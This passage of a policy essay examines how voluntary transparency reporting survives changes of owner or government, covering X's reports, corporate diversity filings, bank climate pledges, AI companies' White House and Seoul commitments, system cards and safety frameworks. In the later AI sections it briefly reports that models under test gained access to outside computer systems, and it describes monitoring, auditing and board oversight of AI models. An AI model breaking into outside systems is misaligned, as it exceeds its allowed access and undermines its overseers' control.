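The company, which Musk had by then renamed X, published its next global report in September 2024. It was the first since the takeover, according to ABC News' *X releases its first transparency report since Elon Musk's takeover*. The report covered January to June 2024 and skipped the previous eighteen months. Suspended accounts had risen from 1.6 million in the first half of 2022 to 5.3 million, but the gap meant readers couldn't tell when the rise began. The figures for posts were even harder to compare, because Twitter had counted posts it removed, while X counted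 posts it "removed or labeled".

Digiday interpreted the report's return as part of an effort to win back advertisers. That seems plausible, since many had left because they worried about what their ads would appear beside. X's *Global Transparency Report H2 2024* covers the next six months and appears to be the latest in the series. If so, the global report has lapsed a second time.

Researchers lost more than the readers of these reports did. In February 2023 Twitter announced it would end free access to its API, which lets outside software collect posts in bulk. Musk said scammers were abusing the free service. More than 83 organizations and 450 individuals signed a protest, according to the Knight Institute's *Coalition for Independent Technology Research urges Twitter to keep API free*. The new prices for large-scale access were $42,000 to $210,000 a month. Nieman Lab calculated that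 the most expensive tier supplied 80% less data than an earlier feed for researchers, at about 400 times the price.

A later survey of 167 affected researchers found that the change had led them to cancel, halt or move more than 100 projects (Columbia Journalism Review, *What happened to academic research on Twitter*, 2023). The survey targeted people the change had hurt, so it can't show what share of all Twitter research suffered. Reddit soon restricted its own free access. *Post-Post-API Age* (2025) notes that platforms could always change or close these channels at their discretion, even when researchers relied on them most.

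Twitter also left the EU's Code of Practice on Disinformation, which it had joined before the sale. Under this voluntary agreement, platforms report on how they deal with false information. JURIST's *Twitter pulls out of EU Code of Practice on Disinformation* (2023) reports 34 signatories. Early in 2023, Twitter was the only major platform to submit an incomplete report, according to Time's *Twitter Withdraws From EU Disinformation Code, Commissioner Says*. In May, the EU commissioner Thierry Breton announced that Twitter had withdrawn. Silicon UK's *Twitter Quits EU Code Of Practice On Disinformation* reported that the company neither confirmed this nor answered questions about it.

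### What X published because the law required it

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires the largest online platforms to report on their moderation every six months. Breaches can cost a company up to 6% of its worldwide turnover, according to UTS's *Nowhere to hide*. The European Commission's *How the Digital Services Act enhances transparency online* lists seven such reports from X between November 2023 and August 2026. X published the first two while it was publishing no global report.

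X has also kept publishing a yearly report on terrorist content, which another EU law requires. Its *TERREG Report 2025* records the removal of 3 accounts and 12 posts on the orders of European authorities, a count so small that hardly anyone would have missed it if X had not published it.

| Disclosure | What it rested on | After the sale |
|---|---|---|
| Global transparency report | Company policy | Replaced by a blog post, then absent for eighteen months of data, then resumed for 2024 |
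| Free API | Company policy | Ended in 2023 |
| Reports under the disinformation code | Pledge to the EU | One incomplete report, then withdrawal |
| Six-monthly moderation report | EU law | Seven published by August 2026 |
| Yearly terrorist content report | EU law | Still published for 2025 |
| Public archive of advertisements | EU law | Published, but with errors that drew a fine |
| Researchers' access to public data | EU law | Obstructed, which drew a fine |

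The last two rows complicate the case for compulsory disclosure. On 5 December 2025, after a two-year investigation, the European Commission fined X €120 million for three breaches of the DSA. According to *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act* (Bellissens, 2026), X had obstructed researchers who applied for data, its advertising archive contained incorrect information, and the third breach concerned its blue checkmarks, which anyone could buy.

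X then promised free access for eligible researchers, faster decisions on their applications and a better archive. The European Commission approved this plan in July 2026 and gave X six months to carry it out (*Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act*, 2026). A board of national regulators had judged the plan insufficient, mainly because of how X proposed to audit the changes. Even if X meets the deadline, researchers will have waited nearly four years since X announced the end of free access.

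The results probably differ because some duties are easier for outsiders to check than others. Anyone can see whether a report due in February is online. Access to data depends on thousands of small decisions about who qualifies and how soon to reply, and a company can delay these for years before a regulator has assembled a case.

The DSA reports also cover only the EU. In the first half of 2022, the governments of Japan, South Korea, Turkey and India asked Twitter to remove content most often. None of these countries is in the EU, so the DSA reports could not show their requests to X during the missing eighteen months.

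The reports are also not reliably informative. In August 2026 a Danish government centre, the Center for sociale medier, tech og demokrati, examined the first reports to use a standard format, from eight social networks including X. *Et glansbillede af gennemsigtighed* (2026) concludes that the reports are a step forward but still contain errors and gaps. Snapchat had put 91% of its moderation decisions into a vague "other" category. After it changed its reporting method, the number of complaints it listed about sexual abuse of minors fell from 50,000 a month to about 100. X did disclose in its report that it had no Danish-speaking moderators, which it had little reason to volunteer.

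The Twitter case is an imperfect comparison of legally required and voluntary reporting. The DSA duty began after the sale, so Musk inherited the voluntary report but not a DSA report. By April 2023 he had also cut about four fifths of the staff, which would have endangered any voluntary report.

The law may have helped end the voluntary report, since Twitter listed regulation among its reasons. Trump had made a similar argument when he dropped Obama's casualty summary. But a company can respond to a new law without giving up its older report. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, switched to yearly reporting because of the DSA, and its *2025 Transparency Reports* (2026) promises a worldwide edition with more data than the law requires.

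### Workforce figures after January 2025

Since 1966 the US government has required companies with at least 100 employees to file a yearly form, the EEO-1, that counts staff by sex, race and type of job. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which collects the forms, may publish only combined totals, so a company that wants outsiders to see its own figures has to release its form. This takes almost no extra work, because the company has already filled it in.

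Few companies published their forms until investors began to insist. Marchand Orme (2022) reported that the fund manager State Street was prepared to vote against board leaders at S&P 500 companies that kept their forms private. The table gives the share of companies that published their forms, as counted by the research firm PeopleReturn and reported in *Board & Workplace Diversity* (Morrison, 2026). Each index lists large US companies, and the number in its name is roughly how many it contains.

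| Year | S&P 100 | S&P 500 | Russell 1000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 15% | 5% | 2.8% |
| 2022 | 95% | 66.2% | 38.9% |
| 2024 | 94% | 78.7% | 48.8% |
| 2025 | 62% | 57.2% | 35.8% |

In January 2025 President Trump signed an executive order directing federal agencies to act against diversity programmes in private companies. About a third of the S&P 100 companies that had published their forms stopped doing so that year.

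*Federal civil rights agency moves to stop requiring demographic data collection* (Olson and Savage, 2026) reports that the Conference Board, a business research group, separately counted 24 S&P 100 companies that stopped publishing in 2025 and 60 that still published. That implies at most 84 publishers the year before, ten fewer than PeopleReturn found. The two groups evidently disagree about what counts as publishing, but by either count roughly three in ten publishers stopped within a year.

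Large American companies replace perhaps one chief executive in eight in a normal year, or about 12 across the S&P 100. Even if all 12 companies had dropped their forms, about half of the 24 that did so must have kept the same chief executive. The change of government seems to have mattered more for these forms than changes in company leadership did for profit forecasts.

The campaign group As You Sow's *Workplace Equity Report* shows a smaller decline, from 450 to 358 companies in the Russell 1000 between 2025 and 2026. But it counts any form released in the past five years, so a company that only stopped updating its figures would usually still be included. The 20% fall therefore suggests that some companies also took down old figures.

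The decline appears to have continued in 2026. Morrison (2026), in *Data Signal Selective Workforce Disclosure*, reports that 47.6% of S&P 500 companies disclosed the race or ethnicity of their leaders, down from 72.5% in 2024. Only about a third of the year's reports had been published, and companies that publish early may differ from the rest. Disclosure of more operational workforce measures stayed comparatively steady, so companies seem to have removed the figures that could get them into trouble rather than cut reporting to save money.

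### The companies' reasons and their critics

In May 2014, Google became the first large technology company to publish diversity figures, and others followed within months. Fairchild (2014), in *Why Google voluntarily released dismal diversity numbers*, observed that big companies seldom volunteer information that makes them look bad. The share of women in Google's US workforce rose slowly, from 29.0% to 33.8% in ten years.

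In 2025 Google and Microsoft skipped their diversity reports, while Amazon, Apple and Nvidia published theirs, according to HR Brew's *Some tech companies abandon diversity reports as they go mum on DEI* (2025). All five had kept the same chief executive since at least 2021. Google had kept publishing its report after Sundar Pichai replaced Larry Page in 2015, then dropped it under Pichai. Mark Zuckerberg ran Meta both when its reports began in 2014 and when the last one appeared in 2024.

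Microsoft said it had "evolved beyond" a traditional diversity report to "stories, videos, and insights that show inclusion in action". Readers can't use a video to check whether the share of Black engineers rose. Meta was more candid about its motives. Asked about future figures, a spokesman told Gazetteer SF that it "all depends on the legal & policy landscape" (*DEI is dead in the water after Amazon, Meta decisions*).

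Ani Huang of the HR Policy Association, an employers' group, gave much the same explanation, telling Fortune (2025) that companies would leave out information that might put "a target on their back". The fear had some basis, since the EEOC was already investigating Nike over whether its diversity programmes discriminated against white employees.

Critics suspect that companies also have something to hide. Abi Adamson, a diversity consultant, told HR Brew that the companies were "ending transparency around discrimination". As You Sow (2026) obtained EEO-1 data through a freedom of information request and reported that most companies that had not published their forms had less diverse management than those that had.

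Economists would predict this if companies with weak figures have more reason not to publish them. But the finding covers all companies that don't publish, including those that never did, so it doesn't establish that the companies that stopped in 2025 had worse figures than those that continued. As You Sow also campaigns for disclosure. The political explanation fits the timing better, because few companies' workforces can have changed much between 2024 and 2025.

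The mandatory filing behind these reports is now at risk too. The EEOC was expected to open its system for the 2025 forms in May 2026 but did not, according to Littler's *EEOC Proposes to Rescind All EEO Reporting and Recordkeeping Requirements*. On 21 July its commissioners voted 2 to 1 to propose ending the requirement, which had lasted through ten presidencies. They could start that process without a vote in Congress because the requirement comes from the agency's own rules.

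EEOC chair Andrea Lucas argued that the forms cost employers hundreds of millions of dollars and might encourage them to discriminate in order to diversify. Former Democratic commissioners called the claim about discrimination unsupported speculation. Employment lawyers expect companies to keep collecting the figures privately because they need them to defend against lawsuits. If they do, a future government could ask for the figures again, though companies would no longer record them in one standard form.

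### Leaving a climate alliance without ceasing to report

Banks with climate commitments faced the same change of government. The Net-Zero Banking Alliance, which the United Nations helped set up in April 2021, asked its members to cut the emissions they finance to net zero by 2050. Members had to set targets for 2030 and publish their progress every year. At its height, the alliance had more than 140 banks.

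The six largest US banks all left the Net-Zero Banking Alliance between 6 December 2024 and 7 January 2025, after Trump's election and before his inauguration. Canada's largest banks followed within weeks, and HSBC, Barclays and UBS left that summer. On 3 October 2025 the alliance announced that its remaining members had voted to close it.

A bank can leave the alliance, drop its targets or stop publishing without doing the other two, so you can't tell much about disclosure from a list of departures. When Goldman Sachs left, it said it would still measure and report its progress. Morgan Stanley said it would keep reporting against its 2030 targets. Wells Fargo, however, abandoned both its 2050 goal and its 2030 targets for the emissions it finances in February 2025. A bank that drops its targets may still publish its emissions, but readers can't compare them with a target of its own.

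In 2024, Royal Bank of Canada agreed to disclose how its financing of low-carbon energy compared with its financing of fossil fuels. In April 2025, it declined to publish the figure, citing a new Canadian law against unsupported environmental claims. The law was meant to make such claims more reliable, but it also gave cautious banks a reason to make fewer of them.

Environmental groups accused the banks of giving in to Republican politicians, several of whom had threatened members of climate alliances with antitrust cases. The banks mostly said that they could pursue their goals without the alliance. Testing that claim would require comparing each bank's yearly figures, sector by sector, from before and after it left. The exits show that the alliance could not keep its members once membership became a liability, but its closure is no evidence that 140 banks stopped reporting.

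### Reports that outlasted their founders

Google began publishing counts of government requests for user data in 2010, when Eric Schmidt was chief executive, and continued through two changes of leader, to Larry Page and then Sundar Pichai. Yahoo bought the blogging service Tumblr in 2013, Verizon took over Yahoo in 2017, and Automattic bought Tumblr in 2019. Tumblr says in *Digital Services Act* that it has published reports on government requests since 2013, which would mean the reports continued through the two later sales.

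Reports on government data requests take little extra work to produce, because a company's lawyers have to log each request in order to answer it. The reports are also useful to the company. After Edward Snowden revealed the scale of US surveillance in 2013, technology companies wanted to show customers how often governments asked for data and how often the companies refused. A new leader who doesn't care about openness still has that reason to publish.

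Twitter copied Google in 2012, and Microsoft and Facebook followed in 2013. Once most large companies publish, one that stops invites questions about what it is handing over. Meta has a further reason to continue its related reports on content it blocks under local law. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* ties them to its commitments under the Global Network Initiative, a body in which companies and human rights groups agree on how to handle government demands. Even companies that keep reporting can publish late. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* postponed the company's data-request figures for the second half of 2025 to a later edition.

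Diversity reports were also cheap to produce and widely copied, yet about a third of the largest companies that published them stopped within a year. Reports of government requests have probably lasted better because they make readers suspicious of governments, whereas a count of employees by race makes readers suspicious of the employer, and by 2025 employers could expect attacks from either side.

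A new owner can also change that calculation. Twitter had been among the companies most willing to publish counts of government requests, and in 2014 it sued the US government for permission to release more exact figures on national security demands. Under Musk, the company pursued the case until the Supreme Court declined to hear it in January 2024, but by then it had stopped publishing its regular counts. It resumed that September, reporting nearly 19,000 requests for user data in six months. Musk had attacked the previous management for giving in to governments, but Information Age's *Elon Musk's X now suspending more accounts* (2024) found that X was complying more often than Twitter had in 2021.

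## When the government that received the promise changes: AI companies' pledges

American employers stopped publishing their diversity figures in 2025 after a new government made doing so risky. Unlike those employers, AI developers have made promises directly to governments, and an election can bring in a government that never asked for them.

The largest such change came in January 2025, when Donald Trump succeeded Joe Biden. The leading AI developers had made pledges to Biden's White House in 2023 and to the British and South Korean governments in 2024. They made new pledges to Trump in 2026.

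### Eight commitments to the Biden White House

Seven companies agreed to the first set in July 2023: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more joined that September and Apple followed in July 2024, which made 16. In the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI*, the companies promised to:

1. test their models by trying to make them misbehave (red-teaming), with help from outside experts
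2. share information about risks with governments and other companies
3. protect model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft
4. reward outsiders who find and report flaws
5. help people recognize AI-generated sound and images
6. report publicly on what their models can do, their limits and their suitable uses
7. study risks to society, such as bias and loss of privacy
8. build AI that helps with problems such as cancer and climate change

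The sixth commitment is the main one on transparency. Companies that made it promised to publish a report on every significant new model they released to the public. The report should describe the safety tests, any limitations that affect how people should use the model, the model's effects on matters such as fairness, and the results of adversarial testing. Companies could leave out findings on dangerous abilities if publishing them would be irresponsible. In practice, the report is usually a system card.

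The commitment has no deadline, so a company that publishes its report two months after releasing the model has arguably kept its word. It also does not define "significant".

The scope of the reporting pledge is even harder to pin down. The July 2023 text covered only models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", and gave GPT-4 and Claude 2 as examples of released models that a new one had to surpass. If "current" means July 2023, nearly every flagship model since then needs a report. If it means the day of release, only a model more powerful than all its rivals needs one, and even the second-best model in the world is exempt. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) note in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* that the September version instead compared a new model with the company's own best model. That covers every new flagship, but a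 company can still release a cheaper, weaker model without a report.

The commitments also have an expiry clause. The companies "intend" them to last until regulations "covering substantially the same issues" come into force. A change of president doesn't trigger this clause, which is a strength, but the clause doesn't specify whose regulations count, how much of the list they must cover, or who decides. California's law on frontier AI, in force since January 2026, requires some of the same reporting but does not deal with research on bias. A company that wanted to stop reporting could argue that the clause had been met for that commitment, and a critic could argue that the eight commitments can only expire together.

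Nobody was responsible for settling such arguments. The White House named no monitor, set no date for progress reports and attached no penalty. It presented the commitments as "only a first step" towards binding rules, so it may have expected Congress or an agency to provide oversight later. If so, it had little reason to set up its own for a temporary measure. The commitments remained in place after the administration left office.

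### What the companies had disclosed by the end of 2024

Wang and colleagues created a way to check the commitments, which the White House had not done. They broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the text. Seven indicators cover public reporting and three cover protecting weights. For each of the 16 companies, the researchers looked for documents that the company itself had published by 31 December 2024, and gave a point for each indicator those documents showed it was meeting.

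The researchers made 480 separate judgments. They ignored leaks, press reports and outside analysis, so each company controlled its score through what it chose to publish.

The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, equivalent to 25 of the 30 indicators, and Apple scored lowest with 13%, equivalent to four. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading developers, had the six highest scores, all at least 60%. Companies that had signed earlier also tended to score higher, but all six forum members signed in the first round, so the two patterns are hard to separate.

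The companies scored worst on protecting model weights, with an average of 17%. Eleven companies scored zero, including Meta and Nvidia. Only Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI had published anything that earned a point.

A company that scored zero here may still have had excellent security for its models and seen no reason to publish details that could help thieves. Some signatories also hardly develop their own models, so the commitment never suited them. Wang and colleagues recommend different commitments for companies in different parts of the business.

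The study measures disclosure, but only the sixth commitment was mainly a promise to disclose. On most of the others, the researchers held companies to a standard of openness that the companies had not agreed to. They acknowledge this and reply that firms that make public promises and praise transparency should expect outsiders to judge them on public evidence. That demand seems fair, but it means the 53% does not measure the share of promises that companies kept.

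The scores also cannot show whether the pledge changed anything. OpenAI and Anthropic were already publishing reports on their models before July 2023 and would have earned some of their points without signing. The researchers suggest that, six months after making a pledge, companies publish a report on what they did for each commitment.

The study's evidence stops 20 days before Trump's inauguration, so it can't show how the change of government affected the companies' pledges, but it is still a useful baseline. Anyone could repeat the 480 judgments with documents from 2026, and comparing the two sets of results on the seven public reporting indicators would come close to a direct test of durability.

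### A pledge without its recipient

On his first day back in office, Trump revoked Biden's main executive order on AI. Wang and colleagues point out that he did not cancel the companies' commitments. The pledges stayed formally in force, though he did not want them. He had no need to cancel them, because the companies owed the White House no reports and no official was expecting any.

The change of government soon showed on Anthropic's website, which had a page on how the company was meeting its voluntary commitments (Anthropic 2024, version dated 19 November 2024). MLex counted 72 promises on the page, made over 16 months (*Anthropic publishes voluntary commitments hub in effort to spur standard-setting dialogue*). That period began around July 2023, when Anthropic signed the White House commitments.

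The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, noticed that by early March 2025 Anthropic had removed the White House commitments from its website. According to People of Color in Tech's *Anthropic Quietly Removes Commitments To Tackle AI Bias And Discrimination From Website* (2025), Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark responded that the company still intended to honour them. All Global News' *Anthropic Removes Biden AI Policy Commitments* reported that the deleted text included the pledges to share information on risks and to study bias. Anthropic promised to add a section showing where its work matched the commitments.

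The page has changed several times since. In the July 2026 version, Anthropic (2026) describes each of its practices and lists the related pledges. Under public reports on AI systems, it lists the Seoul commitments and two other international pledges. Elsewhere it lists a 2024 White House pledge on sexual abuse images, also made under Biden. The 2023 commitments do not appear under any of the practices.

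The reporting itself continued. Anthropic says it publishes a system card with each new model family, and its Risk Reports go beyond what it promised the White House. In this case the disclosure rested on several pledges, so when the government that had received one of them changed, the others could still be cited. But a company is harder to hold to a promise it no longer displays. Critics caught this deletion because someone was comparing versions of the page. Anthropic has since made such comparisons easier by posting archived copies for each half-year, and Anthropic (2025) preserves the page as it stood that August.

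Anthropic had the same chief executive before and after the deletion, so if the company was responding to the new government, its incentives had changed rather than its leadership. Clark's answer implies instead that the deletion was a mistake made while tidying the page, and the quick promise to fix it gives that some support.

### The Seoul commitments and their deadline

In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul that Britain and South Korea hosted, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more joined later. The signatories included developers from China, France and the United Arab Emirates, as well as xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which had not signed the White House commitments.

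The companies promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, held in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025. They also promised to be open about how they carried out their commitments, except where publication would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the benefit.

The governments involved changed quickly. Britain elected a new one in July 2024, South Korea's parliament impeached its president that December, and Trump took office three weeks before the Paris summit. If pledges depended mainly on the government that received them, few new frameworks should have appeared.

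Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had published frameworks before the Seoul summit. Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, the Canadian developer Cohere and G42 of the United Arab Emirates followed in the first ten days of February 2025. The timing suggests that the deadline mattered, as did the prospect of attending the Paris summit after missing it. The White House commitments had no deadline or comparable summit.

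xAI published only a draft in time. It said the draft applied to future models and that a finished version would follow within three months. The three months ran out in May, and the finished version appeared in August 2025.

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, listed twelve companies with such frameworks in its 2025 review, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. The other eight of the 20 signatories, including Mistral in France and Zhipu in China, had published nothing that qualified. Neither Mistral nor Zhipu is an American company, so Trump's arrival is a poor explanation for why they didn't publish a framework.

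A deadline secures one publication, and a company can later change its framework.

### Late and missing system cards

No summit enforces the promise to report on each new model, and companies have been less punctual about keeping it. The table lists some well-known cases.

| Model | Developer | Release | System card |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | OpenAI | May 2024 | Nearly three months later |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google | March 2025 | About three weeks later |
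| GPT-4.1 | OpenAI | April 2025 | No separate card |
| Grok 4 | xAI | July 2025 | About six weeks later |

The longest of these delays came under Biden, whose administration had received the pledge. The developers were competing with one another both before and after the election, and releasing a model without waiting for its report brings in revenue sooner. That pressure probably explains more of the lateness than the change of president does, but these four cases were chosen because they drew complaints, so they can't establish a trend.

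When OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025, it told TechCrunch that the model was not a frontier model and would get no separate system card. Whether that broke the 2023 pledge depends on whether the pledge's scope is measured against the models of July 2023 or the best models at the time of release. GPT-4.1 was more capable than anything on sale in July 2023 but less capable than the best models of April 2025.

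Google made its model available to the public in March 2025 but called it experimental, and the pledge covered only significant public releases. That August, 60 British members of parliament signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking its Seoul commitments, as Time reported in *60 U.K. Lawmakers Accuse Google of Breaking AI Safety Pledge*. Google said it was keeping them. The British government, which had received the pledge, made no public finding on whether Google had broken it.

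xAI's case is different, since it had never signed the White House commitments and the Seoul text doesn't require a card for each model. Its delay was a departure from industry custom more than a broken pledge. Staff at rival developers criticized the company in public, and the card appeared in August.

A promise to publish on or before the day of release would have left much less to argue about, because readers could have checked it by comparing dates.

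### A falling transparency score

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, compiled by a team led from Stanford University, covers a longer period. It scores developers out of 100 on what they reveal about how they build their models, what the models can do and how people use them.

| Edition | Companies | Average score | How researchers got the information |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | They searched public sources |
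| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | Companies submitted reports, some with new information |
| December 2025 | 13 | 40 | Revised indicators, with some companies scored for the first time |

Average scores rose under Biden and fell under Trump, and Wan, Klyman and colleagues conclude in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* that transparency has deteriorated. But some of the rise in 2024 came from the researchers asking companies directly, which drew out previously unpublished information. Some of the fall may come from changes in the 2025 edition, which added harder questions about how companies acquire data and monitor use, and scored Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time.

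New entrants alone can change an average substantially. Suppose ten companies score 50 each two years in a row, and three secretive newcomers join in the second year with scores of 15. The average drops to about 42, although no company has become less open.

The individual scores don't follow politics closely either. In 2025, under the same president, IBM scored 95 and xAI scored 14. The five members of the Frontier Model Forum in the index finished in the middle, although the forum's members had led Wang and colleagues' ranking. The two studies measure different things. A company can publish thorough safety tests, which the White House pledge covers, and disclose almost nothing about its training data, which the pledge leaves out.

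The index is reasonable evidence that openness did not keep growing after 2024, but weak evidence that the change of government was the reason.

### A promise to inform only the government

The Trump administration showed little interest in the 2023 commitments, but its June 2026 executive order called for a "voluntary framework" under which developers would give the government access to their most capable models up to 30 days before release. The order stated that it did not create a licensing requirement.

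The same month, the Commerce Department used its powers over exports to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that the result is licensing in practice.

The public learns little from this arrangement. In early November 2026 the administration was refusing to release information about the framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026). Outsiders therefore can't be sure what developers have agreed to hand over, and couldn't tell if a later president quietly let the practice lapse.

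This episode suggests that a voluntary pledge to a government can have far more force when the current government wants it kept. Early access and system cards were both voluntary on paper, but in 2026 a company that refused early access had reason to fear losing the right to sell its best model, while one that published a thin system card had nothing comparable to fear from Washington. A successor who lost interest in early access could remove that force without changing the pledge's text.

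### The Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities

The next pledge followed a summer in which Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI each disclosed that models under test had gained access to outside computer systems, and some developers began calling for a slower pace. On 29 September 2026, Trump met AI company leaders at the White House, and six of them signed a two-page document with him. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the signatories as the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia and the president of OpenAI.

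The document has two names, the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities and the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI. According to *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), Trump published the document on his social network, Truth Social.

Each company that trains and deploys frontier models undertakes to set up four layers of control:

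- internal controls that monitor what models can do and how they behave, during training and after release, including risks from cyberattacks and from biological and chemical weapons
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work and sees that the company fixes any problems
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator that makes its own assessment of the controls
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of them

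Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) goes through the accord's text almost line by line and mentions no promise to publish. The signatories expect the four layers to give the public "confidence that the technology is operating as intended". But the auditor's findings go to the board, so the public must rely on the board's account of them, if the board gives one.

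The accord is therefore mostly a set of promises about conduct. It matters for transparency because it means people outside management will know whether a company's controls work, but it doesn't give them anything to tell the public.

Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Trump called the accord "morally binding" and that the administration announced no means of enforcing it. Trump argued that the models' complexity makes them very hard for outsiders to inspect, and praised the companies' "self-policing". Mark Zuckerberg of Meta described the accord as a start. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center replied that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) summed up the terms as an instruction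 to press ahead, project optimism and "police yourselves".

Duball calls the accord a stopgap for federal legislation, which Trump opposes. The companies may be tempted to break their promise because they gained some of the benefit on the day they signed, when they could point to a safety agreement with the president during a public dispute over safety. The burden of complying comes later, when auditors ask for access.

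### Deadlines without penalties

The September text had no dates. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reported that in October the administration's AI task force adopted its charter and commissioned a report on AI risks from the president's science advisers. On 3 December it agreed on deadlines with the six companies. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reproduces them from a White House statement. The last column is an assessment of how far an outsider could check each one.

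| Deadline | What each company undertook | Can an outsider check it? |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | Only if the company describes the team |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | Yes, if the company or the auditor says so |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls | Yes |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place | Not without seeing the standards |
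| 31 January 2027 | Aim to have independent board members meet and check that the company is complying | No, and a company that aims and fails has kept its word |

The roadmap is the closest thing to a transparency commitment in the arrangement, and it is due only once. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The wording about the board has also softened. In September the companies promised to designate a committee to oversee the controls, but in December they promised to aim for a meeting.

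News reports disagree about how binding the commitments are. LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, calls the deadlines "binding" but adds that nobody knows what will happen to a company that misses one. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes Semafor, which first reported the deadlines, calling the accord "nonbinding". "Nonbinding" is more accurate, since the pledges remain voluntary and no penalty is known.

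Even so, the Seoul experience suggests that deadlines help, since most of the large developers met the Paris deadline without any threat of a fine. In that case, though, each company had to publish a document on its website, and journalists could count which had done so. Gold reports that the task force has only 120 days for its work. Counting from the adoption of its charter on 15 October, that period ends around 12 February 2027, twelve days after the last deadline. Unless the administration extends it, the task force will have little time to check which companies met the dates it agreed.

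### The two White House texts compared

| | Commitments of 2023 | Joint Commitment of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Signatories | Seven at first, later 16 | Six |
| Models covered | New models above a stated level of power, mostly at public release | Frontier models, during training and after release |
| Regular publication | A report on each significant new public release | None |
| Other publication | Red-teaming and safety procedures, in the same reports | A roadmap, added in December |
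| Outside scrutiny | Experts help to test the models | An auditor assesses the company's controls |
| Who gets the findings | The public, apart from dangerous details | A committee of the company's board |
| Subjects | Weapons and cyber risks, bias, privacy, AI-generated content | Weapons and cyber risks, models that break into other systems |
| Dates | None | None at first; two added in December |
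| End of the promise | When regulation covers substantially the same issues | No expiry clause; the companies commit whether or not a law follows |
| Government monitor | None | None named; a task force agreed the deadlines |
| Penalty | None | None |

On paper, the 2026 text is stronger than the 2023 text in several places. It covers models before release and brings in an auditor. Its signatories also accept that "it may make sense to codify these steps" and commit themselves regardless, so a company couldn't claim, as it could under the 2023 text, that a new law had released it from its commitments.

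For readers outside the companies, the 2026 text is much weaker than the 2023 commitments, which gave them a report to look for and grounds to complain when it was late. Under the 2026 text, a company could keep every promise for years while publishing only a roadmap. If its auditing later collapsed, readers would struggle to tell, because the company would not have been publishing reports before the collapse either.

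Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI signed both texts. Microsoft and Amazon, which were among the first to sign in 2023, did not sign the second, and xAI signed only the second. Companies were still willing to make pledges after the change of president, but the pledges moved towards the interests of the government requesting them. Bias and privacy, which Biden's officials cared about, were dropped. The 2026 text does not cancel the earlier promises, so the five companies that signed both are in principle still bound by both.

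The companies have since made further commitments. In early December 2026, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI were among the signatories of the Dumfries House Principles, which grew out of a meeting King Charles III called in Scotland. The Ditchley Foundation, a British nonprofit, drafted the ten principles. LaCasse reports that developers pledge to build models that are "safe, honest and transparent by design" and to keep humans in control, and that it is unclear whether the principles bind anyone. "Transparent by design" doesn't require a company to publish a report or meet a deadline, so it would be hard to show that a company had broken the pledge. The principles have one unusual protection against a change of government, because the King does not stand for election.

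## The right to rewrite one's own rules: AI safety frameworks

Under a safety framework, an AI company writes the rules, tests its own models against them, decides whether the models pass, and can change the rules later. A pledge to a government at least makes the company answerable to someone else. Some laws now require large developers to publish a framework, but the companies still write most of it.

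Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, is the oldest of these frameworks and has the fullest public record. Dario Amodei has been chief executive through all nine versions, so a change of leader can't explain the revisions. The incentives changed instead, as keeping the promise became a greater burden on the company.

### How a safety framework works

A framework starts with a threshold, an ability that would make a model dangerous, such as helping a science graduate make a biological weapon. The company tests its models for that ability. If a model crosses the threshold, the company must have a particular safeguard in place before training the model further or releasing it, and it publishes some account of the result.

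AI abilities are much harder to measure than lead in tap water. Under its current policy, Anthropic would consider its threshold for automated research crossed if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. It would also consider the threshold crossed if the pace of AI progress doubled, or was expected to double, and automation was a plausible cause. If a normal year brought a ninefold improvement, counting both extra computing power and better methods, a year at double the pace would bring an 81-fold improvement (9 × 9). Someone at the company has to estimate the normal pace and judge how much of any speed-up came from AI and how much from new staff or more chips.

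At Anthropic, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy make the final decision on each risk assessment. They also propose changes to the policy, so the people who decide whether a model has crossed a threshold can ask the board to change that threshold.

### The pause promise, from 2023 to 2025

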